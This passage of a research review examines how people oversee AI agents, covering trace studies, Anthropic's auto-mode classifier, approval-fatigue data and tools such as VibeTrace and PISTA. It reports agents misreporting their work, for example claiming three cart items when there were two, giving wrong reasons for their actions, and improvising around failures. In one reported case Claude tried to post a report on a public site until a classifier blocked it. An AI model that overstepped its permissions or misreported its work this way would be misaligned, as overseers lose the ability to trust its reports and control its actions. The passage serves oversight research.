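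| Bo and colleagues | Robot, by moving | Before a handover | No | Choose where to go |
| Koo and colleagues | Car | About a second before braking | No | Steer and brake |
| Du and colleagues | Car | 7 seconds before an action or up to a second after it | No | Refuse an action, on one ride of four |

Stiber's experiment was the only one in which the machine made planned mistakes that people could correct, and its robot asked a question instead of explaining itself. The experiments show much more about what people like and understand than about whether explanations help them intervene in time. People generally prefer to hear from a machine before it acts, and they diagnose a failure better when the machine's message gives the cause. But drivers disliked Koo's combined message, even though they drove most safely with it.

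Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* examined how voice assistants and other interfaces could explain cars that drive themselves but still need a driver ready to take over. In a simulator study with 39 people, drivers preferred more information, but the results indicated that it might slow their response to hazards on the road. At 65 mph, a half-second delay would take the car about 15 meters closer to the hazard.

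## How people oversee AI software agents

AI software agents give their supervisors far more to read than a robot arm or a car does. An agent that books a trip or fixes a bug produces a plan, a running list of its steps, comments on those steps and a summary at the end. Most of this text appears without the supervisor asking for it, so supervisors seldom lack an explanation, but they have to decide how much of the text to read and how much to believe it.

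### What agents show and when they ask

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), Feng, Kim and colleagues looked for common features in the interfaces of 22 agent systems. The features include a step-by-step display of the agent's reasoning and actions, controls for pausing the agent or taking over from it, and rules that users can set for when the agent must ask them. Some agents also have a "watch mode", in which they work in sensitive places such as banking sites and email only under the user's direct supervision. Feng and colleagues point out that watch mode doesn't guarantee that the user is really paying attention.

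Magentic-UI, the web agent that requires approval before it buys something, shows its plan first and then a line of text for each action, alongside a live picture of the browser. The user has to click an icon beside an earlier step to see a screenshot of the browser at that point. Users are therefore pushed the agent's account of its work but have to pull much of the evidence for it.

Some agents now ask for permission much less often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people tired of these requests and stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed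 outside the user's own environment.

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most approval checkpoints with notices, so it depends on the classifier recognizing a dangerous action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user after a block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also be the default in most of its other Claude apps.

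### Finding errors in a trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people catch errors using Magentic-UI's trace, the record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants realized this, one because the agent raised the question and the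 other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Another participant asked the agent to add two side dishes to a pizza order. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many wanted to do other work while the agent ran and come back to check it later, but one said it was hard to go back after missing the moment something happened.

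The second study tested three types of shorter summary, which the researchers made by hand from finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text with citations described the result and linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants could still open the full trace.

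People correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the cited text and 15 of 23 with the specification. Judging an answer took almost nine minutes with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. Each summary came with different tasks, so the difference in accuracy may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This suggests a more general problem, because a sensible series of steps can include one that the agent carried out badly. Similarly, drone four's detour was a sensible response to an obstacle that wasn't there.

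For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement highlighted the corresponding text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could look things up in a browser.

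| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time per wrong answer that participants caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in wrong answers that participants accepted (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

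Hedges' g measures the size of a difference relative to the ordinary variation between results. For the errors participants caught, the averages were 41 seconds apart, and individual times typically differed from their average by about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.66, which a correction for the small sample reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means the redesigned display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

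With so few people, all four estimates are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the time to catch an error runs from a large saving to a slight delay, so the redesigned display may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero, and it may be too narrow because the method treats answers as independent even though the same person gave several.

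The redesigned display doesn't seem to have helped participants catch more errors. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants accepted with the redesigned display but rejected with the ordinary trace.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks marking requirements as met may have made people overconfident. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got one. Someone unsure about a wrong answer may check it again later, but they have little reason to after seeing a row of green ticks.

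The participants in the second and third studies also had an easier job than most supervisors. The agent had finished, they knew they had to judge its answer, and at least half of the answers were wrong. People whose agent is usually right would probably check less.

### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers what people do outside the laboratory. It draws on millions of interactions, including Claude Code sessions from before auto mode became the default. Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own AI model to classify much of the data.

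As people gained experience, they relied less on manual approval and interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

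Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. This is plausible, but interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention than before, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent at the next prompt and have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are probably unusual users to begin with.

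Users also had mixed reasons for interrupting. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how many faults users caught, and the study has no count of the faults they missed.

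On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval or confirmation. These questions are useful when the agent knows it is missing something, but they wouldn't have helped with the pizza order, where the agent reported success.

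In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful user would also approve 97% of them if that share were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they object when they have something substantial to consider. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and few people have strong preferences about routine commands.

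The same article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

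The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would explain the drop, although people who get through 50 prompts in a session may also be the ones who click fastest. The testers may have been more careless than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why they did worse as sessions went on.

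Human approval added very little to the classifier. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%. However, Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmless commands that the classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The company published the results to support a change to its own product. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

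### Who watches a run live

Researchers often report that developers seldom watch coding agents work. *From Review to Reuse*, for example, attributes this finding to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). For that study, the researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

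Most of these developers never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning during a run, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They put more effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the code afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was largely because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to check at the end. Developers don't need to watch an agent closely if it will finish in a minute and its work is easy to undo.

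The finding may not apply to an agent that works for hours. It also relies on what people said about their habits, and agents have changed a great deal since the summer of 2025. Still, it is more consistent with Anthropic's data than it first appears. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user could interrupt 9% of turns by glancing at the screen occasionally.

When the developers did notice trouble during a run, it was usually because the agent was taking longer than normal or the conversation had gone on for too many turns. Like drone four's battery figure, these cues appear only after the agent has been going wrong for a while.

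The developers also used shortcuts instead of reading the agent's work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. These shortcuts save time, but each can fail without any visible sign, for instance when both agents make the same mistake.

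Even developers who spotted a problem couldn't always fix it mid-run. One said redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting throws away good work along with bad, which gives developers a reason to let a doubtful run continue.

### Tools for stepping in mid-run

Some new designs try to make intervening easier. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram while the agent works. Failed actions appear in red. A user can pick any earlier step, tell the agent what to do differently and let it continue from there without losing anything before that point.

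One user asked for a web app that suggests meals, and the agent chose colors and a style the user didn't like. The user went back to the step just before the agent began building, which kept the list of features they had already agreed on. This time, the agent asked about the design before it started building.

To test the diagram, Yan and colleagues asked 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, such as where an error had occurred and what had caused it. Participants answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% correctly with the ordinary text log, taking 100 seconds. Saving nearly a minute could matter when there is little time to intervene. But the questions told participants where to look, and nobody had to notice an error in a running agent.

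In a separate trial, eight expert users completed two tasks with VibeTrace. They typically started from the conversation, used the overview to find a relevant part and then opened the details, rather than watching the whole run continuously. Some cared mainly about the result, while others inspected the diagram often to feel in control. Although the display was push, people used it much as they would a "why?" button.

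VibeTrace also turns users' corrections into instructions for later tasks. On 20 benchmark programming tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 65% to 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An automatic checker replaced the user and always correctly determined whether the agent had succeeded, which a real supervisor often can't do.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula it used, the cells affected and a short explanation. The user can ask a question, edit that step or continue. If an edit affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

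Sixteen people each did one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them. They met 53% of the tasks' requirements with PISTA and 50% with the other version. With PISTA, they also detected slightly more problems (2.1 per session, compared with 1.75), wrote much shorter instructions (13 words on average, compared with 28), and gave significantly fuller accounts of what the agent had done.

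People understood the work better but did not produce clearly better spreadsheets. The same gap appeared in the studies of robots that explain their failures. The spreadsheet test had a small sample, so it could have missed a real benefit. Participants still left nearly half of the requirements unmet when the agent stopped and explained every important step.

Participants used the tools for changing things more than the tools for asking about them. Fifteen of the 16 used the branches, but about half or fewer used the suggested questions or the formula display. It may be quicker to check whether a step was right by trying another version than by asking about it.

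Participants trusted PISTA more, and Sabouri and colleagues interpret this as trust based on checking. However, one participant said this trust made them feel less need to be thorough. That is reasonable if the earlier steps were representative of the later ones, but an agent can get a formula wrong after writing nine correct ones.

Neither PISTA nor VibeTrace was tested under time pressure. PISTA waits for its user, so reading doesn't reduce the time left to intervene. VibeTrace's agent can keep working while the user reads, and going back to an earlier step won't unsend an email.

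### What agents leave out of their own reports

Displays that rely on an agent's own account may also be wrong or incomplete. The developers in Dhanorkar's study had encountered agents that confidently gave the wrong reason for their actions. The 12 developers and designers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed before building VibeTrace also doubted agents' summaries and preferred a record of actions they could verify.

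Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because they leave nothing to check. The same interviewees found that agents could report errors but rarely explained the causes. Sabouri and colleagues cite research in which up to 27% of agents' failures produced results that looked correct but left data or systems in a wrong state without warning.

Obstacles that an agent doesn't report are especially risky, because the agent may improvise a way around them. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Without the block, Claude could have accurately written "report shared" in its summary, and a user who didn't know the upload had failed would have had no reason to ask where the report had gone.

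The software that runs the agent can detect some obstacles, such as a failed command or a missing file, and report them whether or not the agent mentions them. VibeTrace's red marks work this way. But agents recover from many failed actions without harm. In one of Yan's examples, a search tool rejected a request because it had received too many, and the next searches worked normally. Sending a notice for every such failure would bring back false alarms.

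A record of actions also can't show what the agent never tried. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants valued the specification partly because it listed information the agent had failed to find. They also wanted to know which other sources it could have used. One participant in the third study said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

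*From Review to Reuse* suggests how people can better use imperfect records. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs that contained errors, some in the user's prompt and others in the agent's work. They detected errors better with a diagram of the steps than without one, but succeeded mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence. An interface could make this comparison easier by placing the agent's claims beside the results they describe. For the pizza order, such an interface would have shown the three items in the trace next to the two in the cart.
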